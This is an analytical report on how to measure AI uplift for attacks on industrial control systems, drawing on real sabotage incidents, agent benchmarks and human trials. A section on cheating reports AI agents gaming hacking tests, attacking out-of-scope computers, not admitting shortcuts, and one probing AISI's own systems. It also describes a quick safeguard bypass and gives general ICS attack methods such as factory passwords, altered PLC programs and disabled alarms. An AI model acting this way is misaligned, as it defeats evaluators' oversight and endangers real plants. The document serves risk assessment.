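Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, shows how long such methods can keep an intruder hidden. It relied largely on stolen accounts and on tools built into its victims' systems. In February 2024, US agencies reported that it had been inside American infrastructure networks, including those of water utilities, for at least five years, as Hammer recounts. The agencies believe it was preparing to disrupt operations in a future crisis. Nobody has attributed any physical damage to the group, so the case provides no success rate or cost of damage.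 The five years also don't measure difficulty, because the group was apparently keeping its access in reserve. They are relevant to the share of attacks that become public, which may fall if attackers increasingly avoid malware. An analyst would then miss part of any increase caused by AI.

The attack on Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, took far less skill. On 25 November 2023, attackers displayed a message on the controller of a station that pumps water to two townships, saying they had hacked it. The controller was connected to the internet and still had its factory password, widely reported to be 1111. The attackers reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water line, according to Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*. Operators took the controller offline and ran the station by hand.

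Sophos considers the wider campaign probably opportunistic, meaning the attackers hit whatever equipment they could reach and did not choose the town. In their message, they declared all equipment made in Israel a legitimate target. At least 34 of the 75 compromised devices were at water and wastewater systems. The FBI reports that the attackers replaced the controllers' own programs with malicious ones, so they did write some code. But putting a new program on a controller requires much less understanding than changing the existing one so that the plant keeps running in an unsafe state.

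The attackers of 2026 made the second kind of change. They rented servers abroad, installed engineering software from Rockwell, Schneider Electric and Siemens, and used it to connect to badly configured controllers on the internet. They copied the project files, which contain a controller's program and settings, and changed or deleted parts of them. At one site, the attackers kept the logic that the rest of the process depended on but added instructions that overrode safe operating limits. The FBI also found that changes had disabled critical shutdown and alarm functions, so a system could become unsafe without warning to the operators.

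The July attacks on water systems were often cruder. The attackers changed addresses and passwords on the controllers, which locked the utilities out, and in more serious cases also altered the programs. Besides the loss of water pressure, the attacks caused local flooding and a pumping-station failure in Clayton County, Georgia, according to Báo Mới.

None of this required custom malware, but it did take preparation. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) reports that Unit 42 found more than 65 servers. Between March and June 2026, one server gained tools for another family of industrial equipment every month. IntelFusions reports that the group had leased some of its servers more than two years before the US government's warning of April 2026, so it began preparing when AI models were much weaker. Even if the group kept all 65 servers for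 18 months, they would cost about $35,000 at an invented price of $30 a month each. Labour and software licences would add an unknown amount, but a modest criminal group could afford the servers.

This method doesn't require AI. The attackers may still have used it, for example to read the project files, but an analyst can't infer that from how much the campaign achieved.

### What legitimate tools do to the baseline

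An attacker with a choice of methods will normally take the cheapest one that works. Uplift in cost therefore depends on the cheapest method at each point in time, not on the savings within one particular method:

> cost uplift = cost of the cheapest method without AI ÷ cost of the cheapest method with AI

Suppose an attacker wants to stop a pumping station (the figures here are invented). Writing custom malware would take 40 person-months, while using the vendor's own software would take 4. An AI model that writes code cuts the malware work to 10 person-months but doesn't speed up the other method. An analyst who uses Stuxnet or another custom program as the baseline will report a fourfold uplift. The true uplift is zero, because the attacker would use the vendor's software with or without the model.

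A baseline drawn from Stuxnet would therefore greatly overstate how much work AI saves an attacker who only wants to stop a process. It remains relevant for slow, hidden sabotage of a well-protected plant, where the vendor's software may not be enough. Even there, attackers may now need less custom work than Stuxnet did. Langner estimates that most of Stuxnet's development cost went into concealment, including showing operators normal readings. In 2026, the attackers changed the values on operators' screens and disabled alarms without custom malware. This was much cruder than Stuxnet's deception, which had to last for months, but it could be enough for an attacker who needs to fool operators for only one night.

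Living off the land also creates work that AI may be good at. Attackers who bring their own malware can test it in advance, but those who rely on tools already at the plant have to understand an unfamiliar system after breaking in. They can learn a lot from a stolen project file, but only if they can work out what each part of the program controls. Symantec's researchers had Stuxnet's complete code and still could not tell whether an address belonged to a pump or a conveyor belt. A language model can explain an unfamiliar control program in minutes, but its explanation may be wrong.

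Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechTarget she worries that anyone determined enough can now learn how a process works by feeding public technical drawings and manuals into an AI model. Kaspersky suggests that industrial companies might also enter their own problems into public AI models, and that attackers could later use the knowledge those models accumulate. This second route is more speculative because it depends on whether the AI company trains on those conversations, and advice about one plant may not apply to another.

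For this kind of attack, AI would therefore help mainly with reading and interpretation, which an estimate based on how quickly a model writes code would miss. In the example above, if AI cut the work of learning the system from 4 person-months to 1, the same model would provide a fourfold uplift instead of none, for a reason the Stuxnet baseline does not capture.

### Is process knowledge the remaining barrier?

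Many security researchers think that attackers now have access to enough equipment and mainly lack the knowledge to damage it. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) describes many modern attempts on industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security goes further and attributes the whole difference between a destroyed plant and a failed attack to knowledge of the process. If that is right, an AI model that supplies this knowledge would remove the last major obstacle.

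The best evidence for the claim is the May 2026 attack on the Israeli food producer, whose plant had two carbon dioxide refrigeration systems. The intruder got into the company's network with remote-access software disguised as a Microsoft update, according to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*, which relays findings by Profero, the firm that handled the response. No malware ran on the controllers.

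On the older system, the attacker changed temperatures, safety limits and alarms, and engineers restored the system the same night. On the newer one, the attacker also erased the controller's configuration and forced important valves to stay open. The system vented its gas, and three compressors were destroyed. Engineers had to trace every wire in the electrical panel to rebuild the configuration, and the attacker had changed the password to slow them down. Profero concluded that the attacker needed only the controller's normal settings and an understanding of thermodynamics.

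This shows that an attacker can destroy machinery without custom code on the controllers. It is weaker evidence that the attacker understood refrigeration, because investigators inferred that knowledge from the damage. The choice of valves suggests such knowledge, but the attacker changed a great many settings, and someone who knew nothing about refrigeration might also have destroyed one of the two systems by luck. The older system may have survived because it lacked the same remotely controlled valves, or because the attacker had no equally good plan for damaging it.

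The French attacks five months later are a counterexample. *France blames Iran for ‘unprecedented’ supermarket fridge cyberattack* (Ronald and Bairin, 2026) reports that the attackers switched on the defrost cycles built into the refrigerators. Temperatures rose above 50°C in some units. The campaign hit about 700 sites, and at least 15 fires broke out. One supermarket owner estimated the total cost at tens of millions of euros. According to The Straits Times, experts told Reuters that the attack appeared to have been easy to carry out. It takes no expertise to know that a warm freezer spoils food, and the attackers did not need to foresee the fires.

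How much process knowledge an attacker needs depends on how obvious the damaging action is, so these attacks do not show that such knowledge is unimportant. In a supermarket freezer, the function that ruins the contents is part of the normal controls. To destroy a compressor, an attacker has to know which combination of settings will break it, and a chemical plant or power grid may have many layers of protection that the attacker also has to understand. Process knowledge may well be the main barrier to lasting damage at such sites, but it does not explain the lack of attacks on simple equipment well, since that equipment could have been just as easy to damage years ago.

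Some failures have other explanations. Kaspersky ICS CERT reports that Sweden's civil defence minister attributed the failure of a 2025 attack on a thermal power plant to the plant's built-in protection. Better process knowledge might have helped the attackers get around that protection, but not if it was a mechanical device that did not respond to commands. Other attackers do not want to cause physical harm. Harrington argues that organised criminals mostly want money, and that hurting people is bad for business. A model that explains how compressors work will not give attackers a motive if they lack one.

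The attackers may also have learned from experience which functions to use, with or without an AI model. France blames the Shahid Kaveh unit for the attack on its supermarkets and describes Cyber Isnaad Front, which claimed the attack in Israel, as one of the unit's fronts. Iran denies responsibility for the attacks in France. If the attribution is right, the people who attacked hundreds of refrigeration systems in October had already sabotaged another one in May.

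### Extending the earlier trend

The right baseline for an uplift estimate is the number of attacks that would have happened in the same year without AI. If attacks were already increasing before AI, that number is higher than the pre-AI level, so the analyst has to extend the earlier trend.

The available figures suggest that physical consequences from cyberattacks were already increasing before AI. Waterfall Security's *2025 OT Cyber Threat Report* found a 146 percent increase in the number of sites that suffered such consequences. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that their models gave state hackers only limited help, and Google reached a similar conclusion a year later, as Hammer notes. If those companies were right, most of the increase must have had other causes. However, they were assessing their own products and could see only the attackers who used them.

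One year's increase is a poor basis for a forecast. A single campaign against many connected sites could have caused the whole 146 percent rise, and it might not happen again. At that pace, the number of sites would multiply by 2.46 each year and by about six over two years, so an analyst who used it as a baseline could see a sixfold increase and conclude that AI had no effect. Waterfall also counted 57 attacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget, but the two figures can't form one series because attacks and affected sites are different units.

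Estimates of AI uplift depend heavily on the assumed growth in attacks without AI. Suppose there were 4, 6 and 9 attacks in the last three years before AI became useful, and 30 two years later (the figures are invented). The table shows the apparent uplift under different assumptions about that growth.

| Assumed growth per year without AI | Attacks expected two years later | Apparent uplift from AI |
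|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3.3 times |
| 30 percent | 15 | 2.0 times |
| 50 percent | 20 | 1.5 times |
| 80 percent | 29 | 1.0 times |

The counts grew by 50 percent a year, so the natural estimate of uplift is 1.5. But there were so few attacks that chance could easily have produced the same counts if the true growth rate were 30 or 80 percent. The uplift could therefore be anything from none to a doubling, and this range doesn't account for undetected attacks.

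The analyst also has to decide when AI became useful to attackers. Choosing an early date leaves fewer years for estimating the trend before AI, while choosing a late one includes some of AI's effect in that trend, so the estimated uplift will be too small. The analyst has to allow separately for the war with Iran, because no trend from the years before 2026 includes it.

If AI is the main cause of the increase, attacks by groups with no stake in the war should also have risen. Counting attacks per thousand exposed controllers would remove some of the effect of growing exposure, if someone repeated the same scan for them every year.

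An analyst could also compare attacks that AI would be expected to help with and attacks that it wouldn't. Suppose, again with invented figures, that break-ins with factory passwords doubled while attacks that rewrote an unfamiliar control program rose sixfold. If the war, exposure and reporting affected both kinds equally, the remaining factor of three would estimate AI's effect, though it would also include anything the attackers had learned through practice. CyberAv3ngers went from leaving slogans on screens to rewriting safety logic in less than three years, and a persistent group might have managed that without AI.

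## Direct tests of AI agents on industrial systems

The number of real attacks recorded depends on wars, exposed equipment and changes in reporting as well as on AI. Laboratory tests avoid most of these other influences. Researchers give an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and act on the results) an isolated industrial target and record how far it gets without human help. They can repeat the same attack dozens of times, which is impossible with a real one. But they also choose where the attack begins, how the plant behaves and what counts as success, and each choice could change the result a great deal.

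### Cooling Tower

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, has built two cyber ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In both, the agent starts with network access and must complete all the steps.

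AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections, so AISI cautioned that the result did not necessarily show weakness in OT. GPT-5.5 also got stuck on the IT steps that come before the control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

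These failures are poor evidence of how well the agents can attack control systems, because the agents got stuck before reaching one. Any test in which each step depends on the one before has this weakness. An agent that gets stuck early receives the same score whether it could have done the industrial steps perfectly or not at all.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. Since three attempts got through every step, at least 3 in 10 of the attempts that reached the control system also got through that part. The share may have been much higher, since some or all of the seven failures could again have happened on the IT side.

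Ten attempts leave a wide margin of error. For 3 successes in 10, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 percent. On The Last Ones, the newer checkpoint succeeded 6 times in 10, twice as often as the earlier one, but if the two were equally capable, the newer one would still lead by at least that much about 18 percent of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower is stronger evidence, because one success is enough to show that a model can complete it.

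Results like these also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated from a separate set of shorter hacking tasks that the length of task a model could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then beat that trend. Anyone who concluded from the April failure that AI could not yet attack industrial systems would have been wrong within weeks, even though no new model had come out. The titles and summaries of the posts AISI published up to late October mention no later Cooling Tower result. Developers have released stronger models since May, and the best of these models would probably succeed more often than 3 times in 10.

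AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and expects a larger budget would improve the results. A state could easily pay for more tokens, while a lone amateur might run out of money well before the limit.

### Real controllers and simulated plants

PLCBench starts at the controller, where Cooling Tower ends. Zhou and colleagues connected four commercial PLCs, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to simulations of four small processes: a single tank, a heater, a vessel in which the agent had to raise both level and temperature, and a set of four linked tanks. The PLCs ran real control programs, and the simulations supplied their sensor readings and reacted to their commands. Each of five AI models tried every combination of PLC and process three times, for 240 runs in total.

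The agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and a limited view of what the process was doing. It did not receive the control program, the protocol the PLC used, or a list of which stored values controlled which equipment. It had an hour and 100 actions. To succeed, it had to hold the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds, for example by keeping the tank more than 85 percent full.

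The team checked beforehand that each process stayed out of the harmful state without interference, so success required an intervention. They also checked that a script with full knowledge of the set-up could reach the goal, so a failure did not mean that the task was impossible. They based the scores on recordings of the network, the PLC and the simulated process, not on the agent's own account.

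| Stage reached | Runs out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the PLC | 142 |
| Changed any stored value | 141 |
| Changed a value the process depends on | 137 |
| Kept the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the harmful goal for 30 seconds | 75 |

Most failed runs stopped at one of two stages. In 98, the agent never read valid data from the PLC. In another 62, it changed a relevant value but did not achieve the lasting effect. Only five stopped in between, after the agent had read valid data but before it changed a relevant value.

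Whether an agent could read data depended heavily on the equipment. Agents read data in all 60 runs against the Siemens PLC and 58 against the Schneider, but in only 12 each against the Beckhoff and the Mitsubishi. When the team ran the four processes on a software controller with one common protocol, agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs. The difficulty of reading data from some PLCs may matter little to attackers like CyberAv3ngers, who installed the vendors' engineering software, because that software can already communicate with the PLC. Zhou and colleagues likewise think this difficulty slows an attack but is not a lasting defence. Agents that could read data could almost always change it too, but the team had deliberately left the PLCs open to changes.

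The later failures had more to do with the physical process. Of the runs that changed a relevant value, 25 of 34 reached the goal with the single tank, but only 11 of 33 did with the four linked tanks, where the agent had to keep one tank nearly full and another about half full. In 90 matched runs, showing the agents more of what was happening in the process raised the share of relevant changes that led to a lasting effect from 44 to 64 percent. Attackers who control an operator's screen, as in Ukraine in 2015, may have an even better view.

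### How much process knowledge PLCBench tests

The overall success rate was 31 percent, but it varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 reached the goal in 38 of its 48 runs (79 percent), while the other four models together reached it in 37 of 192 (19 percent). An attacker would use the best model they could get, so the average is the wrong number for most risk estimates.

GPT-5.5 also had far less trouble with the physical process. In 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value, it reached the goal of pushing a simple process into a harmful state and keeping it there. The other models did so in 37 of 97 such runs. The comparison between models reflects willingness as well as ability, because the team counted refusals as failures.

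Attackers such as Stuxnet's had to acquire knowledge of their target in advance. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a capable agent is becoming able to work out part of that knowledge during the attack. Their results support this for small processes with quick feedback. The agents learned by experiment, following instructions to change one value or a small group of values, check whether the PLC had stored the change, and then watch the process.

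That method would be much riskier in a working plant. An operator might notice the first unexplained change, and one mistake could shut the plant down, as one did in the Triton attack. The simulated plants had no operators and were far simpler than the enrichment plant that Stuxnet attacked, which had thousands of centrifuges. An agent that can learn within minutes how a tank responds might not be able to learn how to wear out a centrifuge slowly without anyone noticing.

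The harmful goals were also fairly mild. The target range for the single-tank goal began at 85 percent full, while the controller's own protection activated at 90 percent. The range for the heater goal began at 130°C, with automatic cooling above 135°C. The team rightly points out that protection set only for extremes can let an attacker reach dangerous states. But whether 30 seconds in such a state would damage anything depends on the plant, and the study did not model equipment damage.

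The test was harder in one respect than the task recent attackers faced. Its rules barred agents from managing the controller itself, so they could change stored values but not replace the controller's program. The 2026 attackers altered the programs at several sites.

### Digital substations and specialist tools

PLCBench left its agents to work out each protocol with publicly available software. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested how much agents improve when somebody has already done that work. Its 81 tasks concern digital substations, where breakers and protective relays exchange data over a network. In 30 tasks the agent interprets configuration files, in another 30 it analyses recorded network traffic, and in the remaining 21 it acts on a live virtual device, for example by opening a breaker. For the live tasks, the team checked whether the device's state had actually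 changed.

The agents used either ordinary command-line software or tools the team had written for substation protocols. The team's tools made the largest difference on the live tasks.

| Model | Live tasks, ordinary software | Live tasks, specialist tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1 percent | 98.1 percent |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3 percent | 76.6 percent |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9 percent | 57.2 percent |
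| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2 percent | 82.6 percent |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5 percent | 82.4 percent |

These numbers are somewhat uncertain because the overall averages in the paper's text do not match those in its table. Both sets show a gain of 18 to 20 percentage points from the tools across all 81 tasks, so the main finding probably holds.

The models already knew the terminology of the substation standard, but they had trouble applying it to a live device over several steps and often tried to change read-only values. The specialist tools made much of this easier, but people who understood substations had to write them. An amateur with only the model would, at best, do about as well as the results in the middle column. However, anyone who obtains a copy of the tools can use them.

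Part of the improvement may not be AI uplift, because a human attacker without AI could use the same tools and might also improve a great deal. A fair comparison would give the tools to attackers both with and without AI.

CritBench's devices are not connected to a power grid, so when an agent opens a breaker, only a value in the record of the device's state changes. The test cannot show whether anyone would lose power or for how long. In Kyiv in 2016, the attackers could open breakers but failed to disable the protective relays, and Keppler and colleagues found that models also did poorly on similar tasks. GPT-5.1 scored 98.1 percent with the tools, which suggests that better models may soon overcome this weakness, at least on virtual devices.

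Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States used a similar arrangement for defence. They built tools that let Claude carry out chains of attack steps, then had it reproduce attacks on a model water treatment plant. According to Anthropic, the laboratory estimates that this took three hours instead of multiple weeks. If the slower method takes two 40-hour weeks, using Claude was about 27 times faster. This is closer to a measure of uplift than a success rate is, because it compares work with and without AI. But the "multiple weeks" is an estimate, and the people using Claude were experts who had built its tools, so someone without their knowledge might not save as much time.

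### When agents break the rules of a test

A high score is useful only if the agent earned it by doing the task. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Without being prompted to do so, the agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not part of the exercise, and probed the testing software to see if it would reveal the answer.

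AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI used another language model to search the records of each run for cheating. This method can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, and AISI suspects that much depends on how a developer trains its models.

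Asking the agents about the shortcut was not a reliable check. They did not always acknowledge taking it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

Undetected cheating matters especially in a test with few attempts. If one of the three Cooling Tower completions had relied on an undetected shortcut, the real success rate would be 2 in 10 instead of 3 in 10. AISI reviews the records of its published capability tests by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. This makes a large error less likely, though reviewers can miss cheating too. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by the research organisation METR.

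PLCBench partly protects against this problem by scoring agents from a separate record of the simulated process, so an agent cannot pass by claiming success. The agent also gets no feedback during the run on whether it has passed. CritBench checks the state of its virtual devices for some tasks, but accepts the agent's written answer for many others. On those tasks, an agent that found the answer online would appear to have understood the substation.

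A shortcut that spoils a test might still be useful to a real attacker. An agent that passes by tricking the scoring software has shown nothing about its ability to attack a water works, which has no such software. But a criminal could benefit from an agent that looks up a published solution, or gets in through a neighbouring computer that the test's rules put off limits. Excluding every run with a shortcut measures the intended skill more cleanly, but it could underestimate what an attacker would achieve.

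The same behaviour limits how realistic tests can become. One AISI exercise was impossible to solve because of a configuration error, and a model attempting it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. It did no damage. AISI says that in a later routine test, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Researchers therefore have a strong reason to keep such agents away from working plants and to use isolated equipment and simulations, as Zhou and colleagues did.

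### A capability score is half of an uplift estimate

All of these tests measure what an AI agent can do alone. In some cases, the agent's score can stand in for what a person would achieve with AI, because a person who can start the agent and leave it running should do at least as well, given the same access and conditions. But none of the tests measures what that person would achieve without AI, which is the baseline needed to estimate uplift.

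Zhou and colleagues did not test control engineers or experienced hackers with no industrial background on PLCBench, so their results are consistent with either a very large uplift or almost none. GPT-5.5 reached the benchmark's goal in 79 percent of runs. Suppose that, without AI, an engineer would reach it in 75 percent of runs and a hacker in 2 percent (both figures are invented). GPT-5.5's success rate would be barely better than the engineer's but about 40 times the hacker's.

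In a 2025 contest run by Dragos, people and AI worked on the same industrial security problems. *Case Studies*, by Alias Robotics, reports that the firm's AI agent solved 32 of 34 challenges and reached 10,000 points in under five and a half hours. Alias Robotics calculates in *Dragos OT CTF 2025* that the agent reached that score 37 percent faster than the average of the five best human teams. The top three teams eventually solved 33 challenges, one more than the agent, which Alias Robotics had stopped after 24 hours.

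This is the company's account of its own product. Even an independent account would not measure uplift, because it would compare an AI agent with skilled people, whereas an uplift study compares people who have AI with similar people who do not. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists uplift studies as a separate method from agent tests such as cyber ranges.

The tests are better suited to comparing one AI model with another. GPT-5.5 succeeded 7.6 times as often on PLCBench as DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. This may be the more useful comparison for a developer deciding whether to release a model, since attackers already have DeepSeek. GPT-5.5's advantage may not last long, because AISI found that the best open models perform about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

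The conditions also differ from those most attackers face. In its standard hacking tests, AISI turns off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, to measure the most a model can do. An attacker using the public version has to get around those filters first. That may not be hard. According to The Decoder, AISI's testers needed only six hours to find a method that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards.

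Defenders make a larger difference. AISI notes that its ranges lack security staff and common defensive software, and do not penalise an agent for setting off alarms. An agent can therefore scan every machine and guess passwords for hours without penalty. AISI plans to add active defences to future ranges. The current scores don't measure how well an agent would do against a utility that monitors its network, and they are probably too high for one that monitors it well.

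### Matching the tests to past attacks

The table below divides an attack into five stages and compares what the reconstructed cases record with what each test covers.

| Stage | Past cases | Cooling Tower | PLCBench | CritBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Malicious emails in Ukraine in 2015; a factory password in Aliquippa in 2023 | Access given | Access given | Access given |
| Movement through IT | Often months inside, partly spent waiting | Tested; both spring 2026 failures happened here | Skipped | Skipped |
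| Crossing to OT | Stolen passwords in Ukraine in 2015; almost a year to reach the safety system in Saudi Arabia | Tested as part of the chain | Skipped | Skipped |
| Understanding the process | Detailed plant knowledge for Stuxnet; operators' screens in Ukraine in 2015 | Only as far as the control-system steps require | Tested on four small processes | Tested on files, traffic and devices, with no physical process |
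| Sustained effect | Mostly hours or days; the attack on the relays in Kyiv failed | Simulated attack with nobody to respond | 30 seconds in a simulation | Changed device settings, with no grid |

No test covers entry, and only Cooling Tower covers the route from the office network to the control system. Multiplying success rates from separate tests would not reliably fill this gap. Mythos Preview took over a simulated corporate network in 60 percent of attempts, and GPT-5.5 reached the PLCBench goal in 79 percent of runs. The product, about 47 percent, would combine two different models, leave out both the first break-in and the crossing between the networks, and assume that agents that get through an easy office network face an equally easy plant. In Cooling Tower, which includes the crossing, the success rate was 30 percent even without defenders.

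Skipping the early stages matters less for a target such as a water works whose controller is on the open internet, because an attacker there starts in nearly the same position as a PLCBench agent, with a reachable device and its address. But many attackers of such sites have chosen much easier goals than the test's, such as locking a utility out of its own controllers, which requires no understanding of tanks or heaters. Even a perfect PLCBench score would imply little uplift for that kind of attack, because people were already succeeding at it without the skill the test measures.

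Security software blocked the final attack on the larger Polish heat and power plant. None of these tests includes software that could stop the agent like that, so their scores are least useful for the well-defended plants where an attack without AI is hardest.

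## Wider human evidence: exercises, controlled trials and larger incident sets

The tests of AI agents have no matching results for people working without AI. Hacking contests, controlled trials and large collections of incidents could supply some. How well each can substitute for evidence from real attacks on plants depends on how closely it resembles those attacks, how many people or incidents it covers, and whether it includes a comparison without AI.

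### Contests and exercises

SWaT is a working water treatment testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017) describes a contest there in July 2016, in which six teams each had three hours to attack the plant. They had prepared in an online round and could spend a working day beforehand observing the plant without interfering. The contest is a clean baseline in one respect, because no AI available in 2016 could have usefully helped the teams.

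The rules spared the teams much of the work a real attack requires. According to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018), which covers two of these events, the organisers released the plant's network layout, protocols and devices a month in advance and gave the teams papers on the defences. Each team chose an attacker profile that limited its resources and access rights, and its points depended partly on how many defences it bypassed. Nobody had to break in through an office network or stay hidden for months. The Triton attackers needed almost a year to reach one plant's safety system, so results from a three-hour slot are little help in estimating how long a whole operation takes. They could show how quickly skilled people manipulate a process once they have the plans.

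Six teams are also too few to estimate a success rate reliably. If three of the six had reached a given goal, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 12 to 88 percent. If all six had reached it, the interval would still extend down to 54 percent.

Ordinary hacking contests are much larger but involve no industrial plant. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports results from a three-day contest with 36 challenges run by the training company Hack The Box. The 120 teams that used AI agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as the 958 human-only teams. Among elite teams the ratio reached 4.1, while less-skilled teams did worse with AI. If teams chose whether to use agents, better organised teams may have been more likely to use them, and their organisation rather than AI would explain part of the gap.

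Other contest studies lack a usable comparison with people working without AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) gave 41 entrants an AI assistant for 24 hours and ran autonomous agents on the same challenges, so it only compares people using AI with AI alone. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a systems engineer with no hacking experience, who was also the researcher, solved four of five challenges with an AI framework. The fifth was also the hardest for human contestants, with a 25 percent solve rate among just four people. Nobody knows how many challenges the engineer would have solved without AI.

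Professional exercises may be more useful for the office-network stages. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) studied the cognitive biases of people attacking a cyber range. The recordings could also show how long people take at each stage and where they give up.

### Controlled trials

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to work with or without AI. The results therefore don't depend on who chooses to use AI, and any large difference between the groups probably comes from the AI. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes a June 2023 experiment that compared AI with ordinary research tools, in which people with varying experience played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines.

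RAND ran the largest recent trial, for the UK's AI Security Institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026, half of whom had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The trial used three attack chains, which covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

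On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for more technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences were generally not statistically significant, which is unsurprising for a trial of this size. If 30 percent of novices could finish the easiest chain without AI (an invented figure) and 48 percent could with it, a trial would need about 110 novices in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. RAND's trial had 157 participants in total, including the technical ones. The result is therefore compatible with no uplift and with a fairly large one.

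Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. The comparison also includes only people who finished. If AI enabled some slower novices to finish, their times would lower the AI group's average speed, and the speedup for a novice who would have finished anyway could be larger than 2.2 times.

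Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI helped them more by giving them some basic skills and the motivation to continue than by helping with every task. In an industrial attack, similar help would let more people get started but wouldn't necessarily let more of them reach the machinery.

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues found clearer evidence of uplift when they counted steps instead of completed attacks. They had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight hacking tasks, either with code written by language models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95 percent interval of 0.16 to 1.71. A second analysis, which treated each task as one data point, gave a 59 percent chance that a random person with the code would outperform a random person without it. This result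 is less conclusive because its interval of 46 to 72 percent includes the 50 percent expected if the code made no difference.

Among people who did tasks both ways, the weaker ones closed an average of 47 percent of the gap to the best performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because people who did badly by chance in one setting tend to do better in the next. Both trials still suggest that novices gain the most. Hack The Box found the opposite, possibly because its teams used agents, which a skilled team can direct at many problems at once and a beginner may not know how to correct.

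Newer agents seem to need much less correction. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND gave its challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer, with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, while participants in the trial had up to eight hours. All the challenges together cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

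The retest had no new human participants, but the trial's results for people without AI still serve as a baseline. Results with AI go out of date in months, while people without it improve slowly, so researchers can reuse a good control group for several generations of models. The uplift on the harder challenges is very large, but any exact ratio would be meaningless because the baseline there is close to zero.

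The retest was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the targets. In one run, a model also used progress that another model had left on the target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders, who may have AI too. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025) studied 58 people and found that, with AI help, they raised fewer false alarms about phishing emails and missed fewer intrusions. Only 24 of them worked on the intrusion task, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a fair estimate of uplift has to allow for AI helping both attackers and defenders.

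### How to run a trial on an industrial system

No published trial appears to have compared people with and without AI on an industrial system. Such a trial could be run safely on an isolated testbed with real controllers and a harmless process, such as moving clean water between tanks. Participants could be asked to hold a tank at a marked level. Mechanical overflow protection and a staffed emergency stop would prevent damage, and the researchers would publish success rates and times but not the methods.

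The choice of participants matters most. Experienced hackers who have never seen a plant and control engineers who have never hacked anything lack different parts of the required knowledge, and AI may help one group far more than the other, so the researchers should randomise AI access within each group. Everyone would get the same manuals and vendor software, stored offline because ordinary search engines now often include AI-written answers. Half would also get an AI model through a monitored connection. A control room operator who doesn't know which participants have AI would respond to anything unusual.

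RAND could learn little about the later steps of its harder chains because few people reached them. An industrial trial could avoid this by starting some participants at the office network, others at the boundary with the control system, and others at the controller. It should also record the furthest stage each person reaches, since recording only pass or fail discards most of the information.

Even this would be slow, because two groups of 110 people, at three hours per person, would occupy a single testbed for 660 hours, or more than 16 working weeks. Researchers would probably have to run most sessions on simulated plants and use the physical testbed to check whether the results hold on real equipment.

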